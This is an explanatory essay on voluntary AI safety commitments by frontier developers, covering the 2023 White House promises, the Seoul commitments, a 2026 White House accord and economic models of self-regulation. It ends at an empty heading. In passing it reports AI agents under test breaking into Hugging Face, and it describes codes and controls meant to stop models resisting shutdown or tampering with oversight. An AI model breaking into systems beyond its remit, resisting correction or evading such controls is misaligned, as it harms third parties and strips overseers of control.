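# Voluntary Limits on AI: Why Developers Accept Them, When Agreement with Government Holds, and Whether Promises Are Kept

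## What voluntary limits on AI are and who has agreed to them

In AI governance, a voluntary commitment is a company's public promise to do or refrain from something when no law requires it to. Since 2023, the developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, have made many such commitments. They have promised to test models for dangerous abilities before release, protect them from theft, publish their findings and, in extreme cases, not build a model at all. Some companies made these promises alone, some jointly with competitors, and some in the presence of a president or a king.

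No one fines a company for breaking a voluntary commitment. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, point out that a company can decline to take part, sign and do nothing, do only part of what it promised, or act so opaquely that outsiders can't tell whether it complied. They also see advantages, because a company under a voluntary code can try different ways of meeting it, pursue goals other than legal compliance, and follow one set of practices across countries with very different legal systems.

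Companies often agree to voluntary limits under pressure from regulatory threat, which is the chance, as they see it, that legislators will impose a law if they do not restrain themselves. The threat can be open. When the Biden administration announced its first set of company promises, it announced in the same fact sheet that it was drafting an executive order and would pursue legislation.

### Who makes the promise and who can enforce it

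The simplest voluntary limit is a policy that a single company writes for itself. Such a policy is generally called a safety framework, and it states which dangerous capabilities the developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. Anthropic has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, an index from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, lists about ten more. The company interprets its own policy and can rewrite it. Unless legislators step in, as California's did in 2025 with Senate Bill 53, outsiders can do little about a breach except embarrass the company.

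Companies can also make promises to one another, mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large US developers. In March 2025 all of its members signed an agreement to share information about flaws in models (such as jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards), about people trying to steal or manipulate models, and about "capabilities of concern" such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks. The Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* says that staff spent about a year settling the scope and legal protections with the members' experts and lawyers, and that the information goes only to other members. The legal protections matter because rivals who coordinate can violate antitrust law. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought that White House backing for information sharing might ease that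 worry. Presumably, members would enforce the agreement by sharing less with any member that received information without sharing its own.

Three Forum members, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, hope to go further and launch their own standards body by early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Self-regulation means rules that companies write, apply and enforce themselves, alone or through an industry body. It includes a single company's safety framework, the Forum's agreement and the proposed standards body.

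When companies make an agreement with a government, such as the 2023 White House commitments, the government can legislate if it is disappointed, but the agreement does not by itself give it anything to enforce in court. On the day the commitments were announced, the Associated Press reported in Federal Times' *Google, Meta, other tech companies agree on Biden's AI safeguards* (2023) that some of them involved third-party oversight, with no detail on who would audit the companies or hold them to account. Three years later, President Trump called his own agreement with AI companies "morally binding", as quoted by Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

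The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI differs in that it is tied to a law. Signing is voluntary, but the code sets out a way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act imposes on developers whether or not they sign, and a public authority enforces the Act. This is co-regulation, in which industry helps write the rules and a public authority recognises, supervises or enforces them.

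### What the limits apply to, and what they cost

People mean different things by "ethical limits" and often misunderstand each other as a result. Some mean limits on use, as when a company refuses to let customers, including governments, use its models in autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Others mean duties of care, under which a company may build and sell what it likes if it tests and secures its models and discloses what it knows. Still others mean limits on development itself, such as pausing, slowing down, or declining to train a model.

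These limits place very different burdens on developers. A duty of care requires spending on salaries, computing time and perhaps some weeks of work before a launch, though a company would do part of that work anyway. Model weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, are the core of a developer's intellectual property, so it has reason to protect them from theft even without a president's request.

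A company that limits how its AI is used loses the revenue it would have earned from the customers it refuses, along with their goodwill, which may be worth a lot if the customer is a defence ministry. But it can still sell everything else to everyone else. The losses from a limit on development aren't contained in this way. A developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose its place at the frontier, and then its customers, investors and staff. Free riders, companies that benefit from others' restraint without restraining themselves, do the most damage to this kind of limit, because they can get ahead while another developer pauses.

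A duty of care can become a limit on development. Testing places fairly little burden on a developer until someone decides that a bad result will stop the release. The 2023 White House promises do not go that far. Ee and O'Brien looked in them for an explicit rule on how test results should affect the decision to release a model, and found none.

### Chronology

- 21 July 2023: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises on safety, security and trust to the Biden administration. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI joined in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024, which brought the number to 16.
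- 26 July 2023: Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced the Frontier Model Forum, to draw on members' expertise in reducing risk and to support industry standards, as Reuters reported in The Star's *Tech giants form AI group focused on ensuring safety* (2023). Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024.
- 21 May 2024: At the AI summit in Seoul, 16 companies from North America, Asia, Europe and the Middle East agreed with the British and South Korean governments to publish safety frameworks. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese developers MiniMax and 01.AI signed up in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported.
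- July 2025: The European Commission published the code of practice for general-purpose AI.
- 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump, agreeing to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports the same agreement under the name Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities.
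- 9 November 2026: Ten companies and six countries signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security at a meeting that President Macron hosted. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral were among them; Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, lists Google, Meta, the United States and China among those that did not sign.
- 3 December 2026: The White House published the first deadlines under its accord, 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027. They are voluntary as well, notes Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.
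- 4 December 2026: King Charles presented the Dumfries House Principles, ten principles that Anthropic, Google, Nvidia, OpenAI and others had helped to develop. They keep humans responsible for the most consequential decisions but do not prescribe a regulatory system, according to The Straits Times' *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI* (2026).

Anthropic and OpenAI have joined all of these, while Meta and Google have joined only some. Chinese developers signed at Seoul but did not join either of the White House agreements or the Paris Call, which matters a good deal to anyone worried about free riders.

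### What the companies promised in 2023

Later studies of whether companies keep their word mostly go back to the eight promises of 2023, so the content is worth having to hand. The White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) and the longer text that Wang and colleagues analyse come to this:

1. Testing. Have staff and outside experts "red-team" models before release, that is, attack them on purpose to find dangerous behaviour, including help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons and cyberattacks.
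2. Information sharing. Tell other companies, governments and researchers about risks and about attempts to get round safeguards.
3. Weight security. Protect unreleased model weights from hackers and from insiders.
4. Vulnerability reporting. Give outsiders a way to find and report flaws, for example through bounties.
5. Watermarking. Develop ways for users to recognise AI-generated audio and images.
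6. Public reporting. Publish what models can and cannot do, and which uses are appropriate or inappropriate.
7. Research on societal risks, including bias, discrimination and threats to privacy.
8. Social benefit. Build AI that helps with society's greatest challenges, such as preventing cancer and mitigating climate change.

Nearly all of these commitments are duties of care. None of the eight prohibits a use or requires anyone to stop building, and the last is hardly a limit at all. Ee and O'Brien found other gaps. The watermarking commitment leaves out text, although text was the main output of most of these companies' models. The companies also did not agree on when a developer may publish a model's weights for anyone to download, a question on which Meta and most of the others differed.

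The July 2023 commitments applied only to generative models more powerful overall than any then on the market, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. Read literally, they required very little of a company slightly behind the leaders when it released its next model. Wang and colleagues record that when the second group of companies joined that September, the White House changed the threshold to the most advanced model the signing company itself had produced.

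The companies also intended to keep their promises until regulation covering the same issues came into force. Most of that regulation never arrived at the federal level. The promises remained in place after President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI.

### What they promised at Seoul

The Seoul commitments went further on one point, with each company agreeing to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Under the text the UK government published as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the framework must set thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. It must also explain how the company will keep risks below those thresholds and what it will do if a model reaches one. "In the extreme", the companies commit "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they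 cannot keep the risks below the thresholds.

As written, that is a strong limit on development. But the company sets the thresholds itself, with input from "trusted actors" such as its home government "as appropriate", and assesses whether a model has crossed them. It may also withhold details from the public where disclosure would increase risk or reveal commercial secrets out of proportion to the benefit to society. A cautious developer and a reckless one could both sign this in good faith and write very different frameworks.

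The signatories also affirmed a list of current best practices that closely follows the eight White House promises, so companies such as Mistral, Naver, Samsung and Zhipu took on much the same duties in Seoul as the American companies had. Twelve of the 20 signatories had published a framework by December 2025, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

### Three positions

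Almost everyone who has commented on these agreements has called them a step or a start. They disagree about whether anything has to follow and, if so, what.

One view is that self-interest sustains the promises, because customers, investors and employees want safe products and a developer that cuts corners hurts itself. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expressed this view at the signing of the 2026 accord when he said, "Safety is how trust is earned." Trump's adviser David Sacks seemed content to rely on that self-interest, and said the companies were "accepting responsibility".

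A second position is that agreement between government and industry should come before law, since neither side yet knows enough to write good rules. Dan Hendrycks, then safety adviser to xAI, took this position in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, saying that the promises made at Seoul help "lay the foundation for concrete domestic regulation".

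The third position is that only binding rules hold. James Steyer, who runs the nonprofit Common Sense Media, said in July 2023 that many tech companies "do not actually walk the walk on a voluntary pledge". Many people hold views between these positions. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio welcomed the Seoul commitments and said in the same statement that other regulatory measures would obviously have to accompany them.

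Much of this disagreement is about factual questions, and there is now some evidence on most of them. Have companies done what they pledged, and would they have done it anyway? Do they keep a promise once it hurts their business? Can rivals slow down together when each would gain by carrying on? Can an external evaluator, a person or body outside the company that tests its models or checks its safety measures, see enough to catch a broken promise? Does the record of other dangerous industries that have tried to police themselves apply to AI?

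People disagree more sharply about codification, which means turning a voluntary commitment into law. Ee and O'Brien asked in 2023 whether the White House promises would help bring about regulation or hinder it, and both sides can now point to cases. All three positions more or less assume that governments want companies to restrain themselves, but sometimes the government is the customer and the limit prevents it from using AI as it wants.

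## The case that developers limit themselves out of self-interest

A company that tests its models, secures them and turns down the occasional sale may be doing so to protect its business. On this view, it expects to lose more without these limits than with them, and it will keep its promise for as long as that remains true. Much of the view's appeal is that it doesn't require trust in the company's good intentions. Its defenders can point to at least six motives, which differ considerably in how much restraint they can justify.

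### What a developer gains

The most familiar motive is to prevent stricter laws. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, calls the threat of future regulation "the most obvious pressure" on an industry to police itself, since legislators have less reason to step in if they see it doing so. When a law is coming anyway, cooperation can make it less burdensome. Delmas and Terlaak (2001), in *A Framework for Analyzing Environmental Voluntary Agreements*, describe firms using agreements with regulators to lighten their regulatory burden, build new skills before their competitors do, and show customers that they behave responsibly. The EU's code of practice lightens the burden in roughly this sense, because it gives developers a ready-made way to comply with the AI Act.

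American legislators also have to think about voters. An AP-NORC poll published in October, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), found that 64% of US adults held that view, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% thought development was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) cites a September Quinnipiac poll in which 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. These polls don't measure how many people would change their vote over AI, which is what would worry a senator. But a politician who campaigned on the issue would not have to persuade many people first.

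A developer can also be sued without any new AI law. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI*, 2026). If courts ask what a careful company would have foreseen, a developer that took the same precautions as its peers, or better ones, has a stronger defence. But if a company published a safety framework and then ignored it, the framework would be strong evidence against it.

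Insurance should also encourage developers to limit themselves, since an insurer can charge a careless client more or refuse to cover it. So far, though, some insurers seem to be withdrawing from AI cover. The Financial Times reported in *Insurers retreat from AI cover as risk of multibillion-dollar claims mounts* (2025) that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to offer business policies that exclude AI liabilities. A blanket exclusion gives a developer no reward for being careful, but it leaves the developer's customers with more of the risk, so they may ask harder questions before they buy.

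### Microsoft and the trust of business customers

Winning customers such as banks and hospitals is probably the best commercial reason for restraint. When they connect an AI agent to their own systems, they can't see why the model does what it does, so a supplier that can reassure them will sell more. Microsoft, which develops models and also sells other companies' models, has heard these worries in both roles.

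On 14 September 2026, Microsoft published a draft of Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026) for public consultation. The draft covers only Microsoft's in-house models. According to Reuters' *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (2026), it would require them never to resist correction or shutdown, to communicate in ways that people can understand, and to count any breach of the code as a failure. An agent that completed its task by getting round a rule would therefore have failed the task, which is a sensible standard after the summer's events. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that the document runs to 37 pages and is meant to guide models from 2027. THE Journal noted in *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) that Microsoft had not yet used it in training,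 so for now the company has only spent some months drafting it.

Four weeks later, Microsoft's chief executive addressed the customer's side of the problem. In *Models as Insider Risks in the Super Intelligence Era*, Nadella (2026) compared a frontier model to a company insider with access to important systems who might make a mistake or fall under an attacker's control. Companies already manage this risk by verifying who insiders are, granting them only the privileges their jobs need, and logging what they do. Nadella wants the same controls for models, placed outside the model so that it can't tamper with them. Under his proposal, the customer decides what the model can reach, no model checks its own work, every meaningful action leaves a record that a human can read, and an authorised person can stop the model in the middle of a task. When a system fails, the company running it should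 promptly tell the people affected.

All this fits the self-interest view well. Nadella's rule that no important outcome should depend on a single model also suits Microsoft commercially, because it sells several. He had already warned in July that businesses using models such as OpenAI's and Anthropic's were giving up their own know-how on top of paying for the service, as Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune. A limit can be good for both safety and the seller, and defenders of the view would say that this is why it will last.

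The essay is also awkward for anyone relying on voluntary commitments, because Nadella wrote that a supplier's assurances "do not relieve us of that responsibility". If customers take this advice, they will pay for brakes and logs that they can check for themselves, and they will place little value on a developer's unverified pledge. They will also pay mostly for protection against harm to themselves. A bank cares a lot whether a model leaks its data but has much less reason to care whether the model could help a stranger make a pathogen, and it's not obvious that any customer would pay extra for a developer to be careful about that.

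### Staff, shared reputation and fear

Researchers who can build frontier models are scarce, and some care how their employer behaves. Anthropic has made safety a large part of its identity, and the venture capital firm SignalFire found in its *State of Talent Report* (2025) that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way. This is at best suggestive evidence that the emphasis on safety attracts staff, because Anthropic was also growing fast, which makes its shares attractive. In the same report, Google DeepMind had kept 78% of its staff, against Anthropic's 80%.

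Developers also share a reputation. The polls above asked about AI in general, and a voter alarmed by OpenAI's agents may not consider that Google's weren't involved. Each company therefore has a stake in its rivals' behaviour, as chemical makers did decades ago. This gives developers a reason to make promises jointly and to warn each other about dangerous flaws, as members of the Frontier Model Forum have agreed to do. It gives them less reason to make sacrifices alone, since the whole industry benefits from the reputation that one company's care helps to protect.

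Finally, some of the people who run AI companies are frightened of what they are building. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said at an Axios event in September 2025 that he saw a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". By July 2026 he had given $1 million to a political action committee that campaigns for AI regulation, according to Nolan, and that September industry leaders were calling for a slowdown. This fear is a basic form of self-interest, because a catastrophe that killed everyone else would kill chief executives too.

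Whether the company acts on its leader's fear depends partly on who owns it. Lenox notes that the owners of a tightly held private firm may be willing to sacrifice returns, which makes restraint easier to sustain. Selling shares to the public would usually make it harder. Fear can also lead a company to race ahead, if its leader worries that someone less careful might otherwise win.

### How the threat of a law makes restraint pay

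Economists have modelled the first of these motives in some detail, mostly with polluters in mind. Suppose that a voluntary measure would cost a company V. If the company refuses, legislators will pass a law with probability p, and complying with that law will cost the company M. Refusing therefore costs p times M on average, and the company accepts the measure if

V < p × M.

Suppose M is 100. If the chance of a law is 0.3, the company will accept any measure that costs less than 30. If the chance falls to 0.05, it will accept only measures that cost less than 5, even though the danger hasn't changed.

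The classic treatment, *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998), models a regulator and a company bargaining under such a threat. The 30 in the example is the most the company will give, and the actual terms depend on who has more bargaining power. A regulator who can make a take-it-or-leave-it offer will get close to 30. If the company makes the offer, it will propose the least the regulator would accept rather than take its chances with the legislature.

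A companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (Segerson and Miceli, 1997), shows that with a single company, there is always an agreement that leaves both sides better off. The more likely a law is, the larger the clean-up generally is, and if a law is likely enough, the clean-up may reach the best level for society. With several companies, free riding can make agreement less likely.

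A company can also limit itself before anyone bargains with it, to head off a campaign for a law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, start from the fact that consumers who want a law must spend time and money to get one. Suppose a law would be worth 50 to them and a campaign would cost them 20. If companies volunteer improvements worth slightly more than 30, the law would add less than 20, so the campaign is no longer worthwhile. If the campaign would cost 45, improvements worth slightly more than 5 are enough to prevent it, so a public that finds it hard to organise gets very little.

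Maxwell and colleagues then looked at US data on releases of toxic chemicals, using membership of conservation groups as a proxy for the threat of regulation. As membership rose, companies released less. This is evidence that pressure works, but the proxy is loose. Members of conservation groups are also customers and employees, so some companies may have been responding to them in those roles rather than to the prospect of a law.

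Political scientists call the same idea the "shadow of hierarchy", where the hierarchy is a government that can impose rules if industry doesn't produce its own. Héritier and Eckert (2008), in *New Modes of Governance in the Shadow of Hierarchy*, studied environmental self-regulation in two European industries and found that the threat of legislation prompted companies to take part. The threat weakened once the companies had headed off the legislation. The two industries then performed differently, which Héritier and Eckert attribute to their different market incentives.

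That result suggests adding a term to the inequality. Let B be what the company gains from the measure through customers, staff and lower legal risk. The company accepts the measure if V − B is less than p times M. When M is 100 and p is 0.05, p times M is 5, so a measure that costs 12 is too expensive. If the company also gains 8 from the measure, the net cost is 4 and the company will accept it. If B exceeds V, the company will keep to the measure even without a threat. B may well exceed V for Nadella's brakes and logs.

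A strong threat isn't always enough, either. Niclas Meyer examined the European intermodal transport industry, which moves goods by a combination of ships, trains and lorries. Self-regulation failed there, even though the industry saw the European Commission's threat to legislate as very credible and public authorities had a fairly high degree of control over the process. The simple model doesn't explain this case. Companies may all prefer a voluntary scheme to a law and still fail to agree on which scheme, particularly if different schemes favour different companies.

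### Why the promises should be cheap

If companies limit themselves only out of self-interest, we would expect them to make promises that require little sacrifice. The record so far fits this fairly well. The 2023 White House commitments mostly covered work the companies had other reasons to do. The commitments also survived when the prospect of federal regulation receded, which makes more sense if keeping them was easy or profitable than if they existed only to head off a law.

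The Seoul promise to stop development in the extreme case is consistent with self-interest, because V is the cost that a company expects when it signs. If a company saw a 5% chance of ever having to give up something worth 200, V was 10, or less if it expected to be able to rewrite the thresholds. If the extreme case occurs, a company guided by self-interest will weigh the promise again, this time against the full loss of 200.

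Governments may even choose voluntary agreements because they require little of companies. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, studies schemes in which a government offers companies modest technical help and good publicity for reaching environmental goals. Lyon argues that these schemes may be weak tools that governments use when political opposition has made a tax impossible, rather than an efficient way to avoid clumsy regulation, as earlier work had treated them. On this account, a signing ceremony can be a sign that mandatory rules are unlikely, and the companies get good publicity for doing roughly what they were going to do anyway.

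The inequality also overstates the value of a voluntary measure by treating the threat of a law as gone once a company accepts one. Suppose the measure only reduces the chance of a law from 0.3 to 0.2. The company would then save 10 on average, so it should pay at most 10, a third of the earlier figure. Developers that can't be sure a promise will satisfy legislators have good reason to keep it modest.

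### Free riders and companies that act anyway

One company's restraint may spare the whole industry a law, in which case each company would prefer that another hold back. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2003) shows with a small example that this preference need not prevent voluntary limits.

Two identical firms each earn $100 if they emit 10 units of pollution, and each loses the square of the number of units it cuts, in dollars. The regulator wants total emissions down from 20 units to 16, and will tax every unit at $4 if the firms don't reach that target voluntarily. Under the tax, each firm would cut 2 units and keep $64 after paying it. If both volunteer, they cut 2 units each, pay no tax and keep $96. If only one volunteers, it has to cut all 4 units itself and keeps $84, while the other cuts nothing and keeps $100.

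| Profits (firm 1, firm 2) | Firm 2 volunteers | Firm 2 stays out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm 1 volunteers | 96, 96 | 84, 100 |
| Firm 1 stays out | 100, 84 | 64, 64 |

A firm does better by staying out if its rival volunteers (100 rather than 96), but by volunteering if its rival stays out (84 rather than 64). The stable outcome is that one firm volunteers and makes the full reduction the regulator wants, while the other benefits without contributing. Dawson and Segerson extend this to an industry of any size and find that some firms will generally take part and others won't. Participation has also been partial in AI, where some of the Seoul signatories had still not published a safety framework by December 2025.

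Defenders of the self-interest view can answer the worry about free riders by arguing that leading developers may gain enough from restraint to act alone, even if they resent doing so. Laws on frontier models fall mainly on these developers, so a law would cost them more than it would cost a small company, and legislators are more likely to notice what they do. If a law would cost the leader 100 and its restraint alone cuts the chance of that law by 0.15, it should be willing to pay up to 15. A small developer with 5 at stake would pay at most 0.75 for the same reduction. The leader probably also has more large customers to reassure.

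The argument gets weaker as the limit gets stricter. In the two-firm example, a target of 12 units leaves a lone volunteer with 36, exactly what it would keep under the tax needed to reach that target. With a target of 11, the volunteer would keep 19, against about 30 under the tax, so neither firm would act. A leading developer might well pay for testing and security on behalf of the whole industry. Stopping development on the industry's behalf would hurt it much more, partly because it would fall behind its rivals, a loss that the example doesn't include.

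Pollution also differs from AI because a unit of pollution does the same damage whichever firm emits it, so one firm can make up for another by cutting more. A careful AI developer can't make up for a careless one this way, because no amount of testing at Anthropic will make another company's model safe. If an accident at the careless company provokes a law, the careful one will have borne the burden of restraint and will still be regulated. It then has a selfish reason to want its rivals bound by the same rules, and Amodei's $1 million would make business sense even if he weren't frightened.

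## The case for agreement between government and industry before law

A developer that wants its rivals bound by the same rules can wait for legislation, or it can sign an agreement now, alongside those rivals, with a government that might later turn the text into law. People who favour signing now think that a law written today would be bad or wouldn't pass, and that officials and companies would learn what a good law needs from a few years under an agreement. Few of them expect the promises to hold indefinitely without a law.

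### Supporters and their reservations

The Trump administration relied on voluntary arrangements throughout 2026. In June, an executive order invited developers to give security agencies early access to the models with the strongest cyber abilities, but gave the agencies no power to block a launch, according to Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026). In August, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia met officials at the White House, and the meeting produced a second voluntary framework. The government kept this one private, which annoyed smaller developers, according to Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). The White House accord followed in September.

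Trump seems to see his accord with top tech firms more or less as a replacement for law, rather than a step towards it. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) reports that on the day he signed it, he promised that the government wouldn't limit AI's development or support calls for "guardrails".

The executives who signed were more likely to call it a beginning. Duball reports that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta told reporters it wasn't "the only thing we will ever do". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* records his view that companies need to build public confidence that the technology works as intended. Amodei also called the accord a start, and said that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion". OpenAI had already gone further in June by proposing a federal law that would build on the voluntary commitments and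 the laws states have passed.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, supports the accord because it dislikes heavy regulation. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls the accord a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about frontier AI unanswered. Cato could still accept a federal law if it replaced the various state laws with a single standard, a condition Londono (2026) sets out in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*.

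The accord's supporters want different things from it. Amodei thinks it does too little, and Cato worries about what might follow it. They can all support a one-page agreement, but they would probably disagree about a bill.

### Who knows what

Frontier models are hard to understand even for their developers, who employ most of the people who understand them best. After the signing, Trump said, "It's very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models." A legislator who wants to require a test for help with biological weapons has to know what a good test looks like, how much skilled prompting raises the score, and whether the test will still be informative for next year's model. Staff at a handful of companies have the most experience with such questions.

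OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* lists government capabilities that no private company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence, expertise in defence against chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and secure computing facilities. Deciding how much help with a pathogen is too much requires both the company's test results and knowledge of what real weapons programmes found difficult, much of which is secret. Because each side holds part of what is needed, both have a reason to work out the rule together. This is a better argument for agreement than Trump's, which supports leaving the companies alone.

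Officials need the companies' information, but they may not need the companies' consent. A drug maker knows far more about its drug than the regulator does, and the law makes it hand over the trial data before it can sell the drug. An agreement is better than compulsion if companies tell officials more when nobody is forcing them to. That is plausible for half-understood problems, which a lawyer might advise a regulated company to keep quiet about, but less plausible for bad news discovered a week before a launch.

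### Speed, deadlock and trying a rule out

Companies can revise an agreement much faster than a legislature can amend a statute. The Seoul commitments, reproduced in *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, let each company change its approach as the science develops, provided that it publicly explains what it changed and why. In 2023 the White House changed the threshold for its own commitments within two months.

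Waiting for law can be slow. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with almost nothing about general-purpose models. Legislators added rules for those models after ChatGPT appeared, and the rules began to apply in August 2025. In the United States, a House task force published its AI report in December 2024, and by September 2026 Speaker Mike Johnson was telling reporters that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" its principles and proposed laws.

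But a company that can quickly strengthen its promise can also quickly weaken it. Legislators also have a standard way to handle fast-moving subjects: they put the duty in the statute and let an agency update the details. The pace of change is therefore a good argument against writing test scores into law, but a much weaker one against requiring developers to test.

Deadlock in Congress may be the more practical argument for agreement before law. Johnson said that consensus there was "elusive". The November elections produced a Congress more willing to regulate, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any bill would have to survive a presidential veto, which takes two-thirds of both chambers to override. Londono sees this as an opening for a light-touch law that Trump would sign. The veto threat also makes the president partly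 responsible for the deadlock, which weakens his administration's argument when it cites the deadlock as a reason for voluntary agreements.

Baird (2026), in *A Congressional Commission on AI Risk is Overdue*, accepts that Congress is unprepared and proposes bringing government and industry together in a bipartisan commission with public and private members. The commission would define the options, as commissions did after the Cold War and after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Companies would contribute what they know, and Congress would decide. Baird wants some steps, such as embedded independent reviewers, required right away, without waiting for the commission.

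The last argument is that people should try a norm before they write it into law. A law that required every frontier developer to hire a certified auditor would run into trouble at once. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposal, finds that neither the certified auditors nor the evaluation methods such a law would need exist yet. An agreement could create demand for both, and legislators could then require something that people already know how to do.

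Suppose a well-designed rule would prevent 100 units of harm a year, a badly designed one would prevent 20, and legislators writing today are equally likely to write either. A law passed now would then prevent an average of 60 units a year, or 600 over ten years.

Now suppose that companies first try the rule for two years, that their promises do half as much good as a law would, and that the experience raises the chance of a well-designed law to 0.8. The trial prevents 30 a year for two years, and the law then prevents 84 a year for eight, for a total of 732. If the law arrives, trying the rule first is better than legislating immediately. If it never does, the promises prevent only 300 over ten years. On these numbers, the trial is worthwhile only if the chance of a law following is above about 69%.

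When Congress is deadlocked, an agreement can be worth more than pushing for a bill. If a bill has a one-in-five chance of passing now and its failure would leave nothing in place, pushing for it is worth 120, which is less than the value of even an agreement that never leads to a law. Congress can also debate a bill while companies carry out their promises, so the agreement does harm mainly if it makes the bill less likely to pass.

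A trial also has to produce results that someone outside the companies can read, because legislators won't learn much from an audit that only a company's directors see.

### The accord of September 2026

The White House accord fills one page, with a second for signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon, which both signed the 2023 commitments, are missing. Mascellino gives the fullest account of its four layers:

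1. Internal controls. The company monitors a model's capabilities and alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developers intend) during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. It also makes sure that its models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal checking team. This team confirms that the controls, monitoring and detection work as intended, and that someone fixes the problems they reveal.
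3. An external auditor or evaluator. An independent outsider assesses whether the controls are working.
4. A board committee. Independent directors receive reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors, and ensure that the company fixes what they find.

The accord borrows its layers of oversight from corporate finance. Since the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, executives of US public companies have had to vouch for their internal financial controls, outside auditors have had to assess those controls at the larger companies, and independent directors have supervised the auditors. A public board also inspects the auditors, and an executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison. The accord includes neither of these last two safeguards.

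Under the accord, companies that train and deploy frontier models "should" establish the four layers. In a contract, "should" usually signals a recommendation and "shall" an obligation. The accord is a little firmer than a recommendation, because the signatories also commit to the measures whether or not they become law. Even so, each company can decide for itself how much the commitment requires. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, objects mainly that developers remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight (*Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, 2026).

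The accord sets no threshold at which a risk becomes intolerable, and none of the four layers requires a company to stop anything. If an auditor reports that the controls don't work, the directors must make sure the company fixes them, but the company can keep training in the meantime. The Seoul commitments were much stronger on this point. The accord improves on Seoul by naming who should check the company, although NPR notes that signatories were already taking some of these measures or had previously promised them.

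The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. The standards body that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning could do this work, but it would leave out the other three signatories.

The accord says that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations." This is the most important sentence for anyone who sees the accord as a trial run for legislation, but it doesn't give a date, a test of success or say who would decide. Opponents of a later law can therefore sign the accord without giving up anything, while supporters can still cite the sentence.

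Duball found no enforcement mechanism in the announcement. Trump considers the accord "morally binding". When he talked about catching people who use AI for harm, he named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which has the most obvious role. The commission can sue companies for deceiving consumers, and breaking a public promise can count as deception. But it would have trouble proving a breach here because the promise is loosely worded.

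### What has happened since

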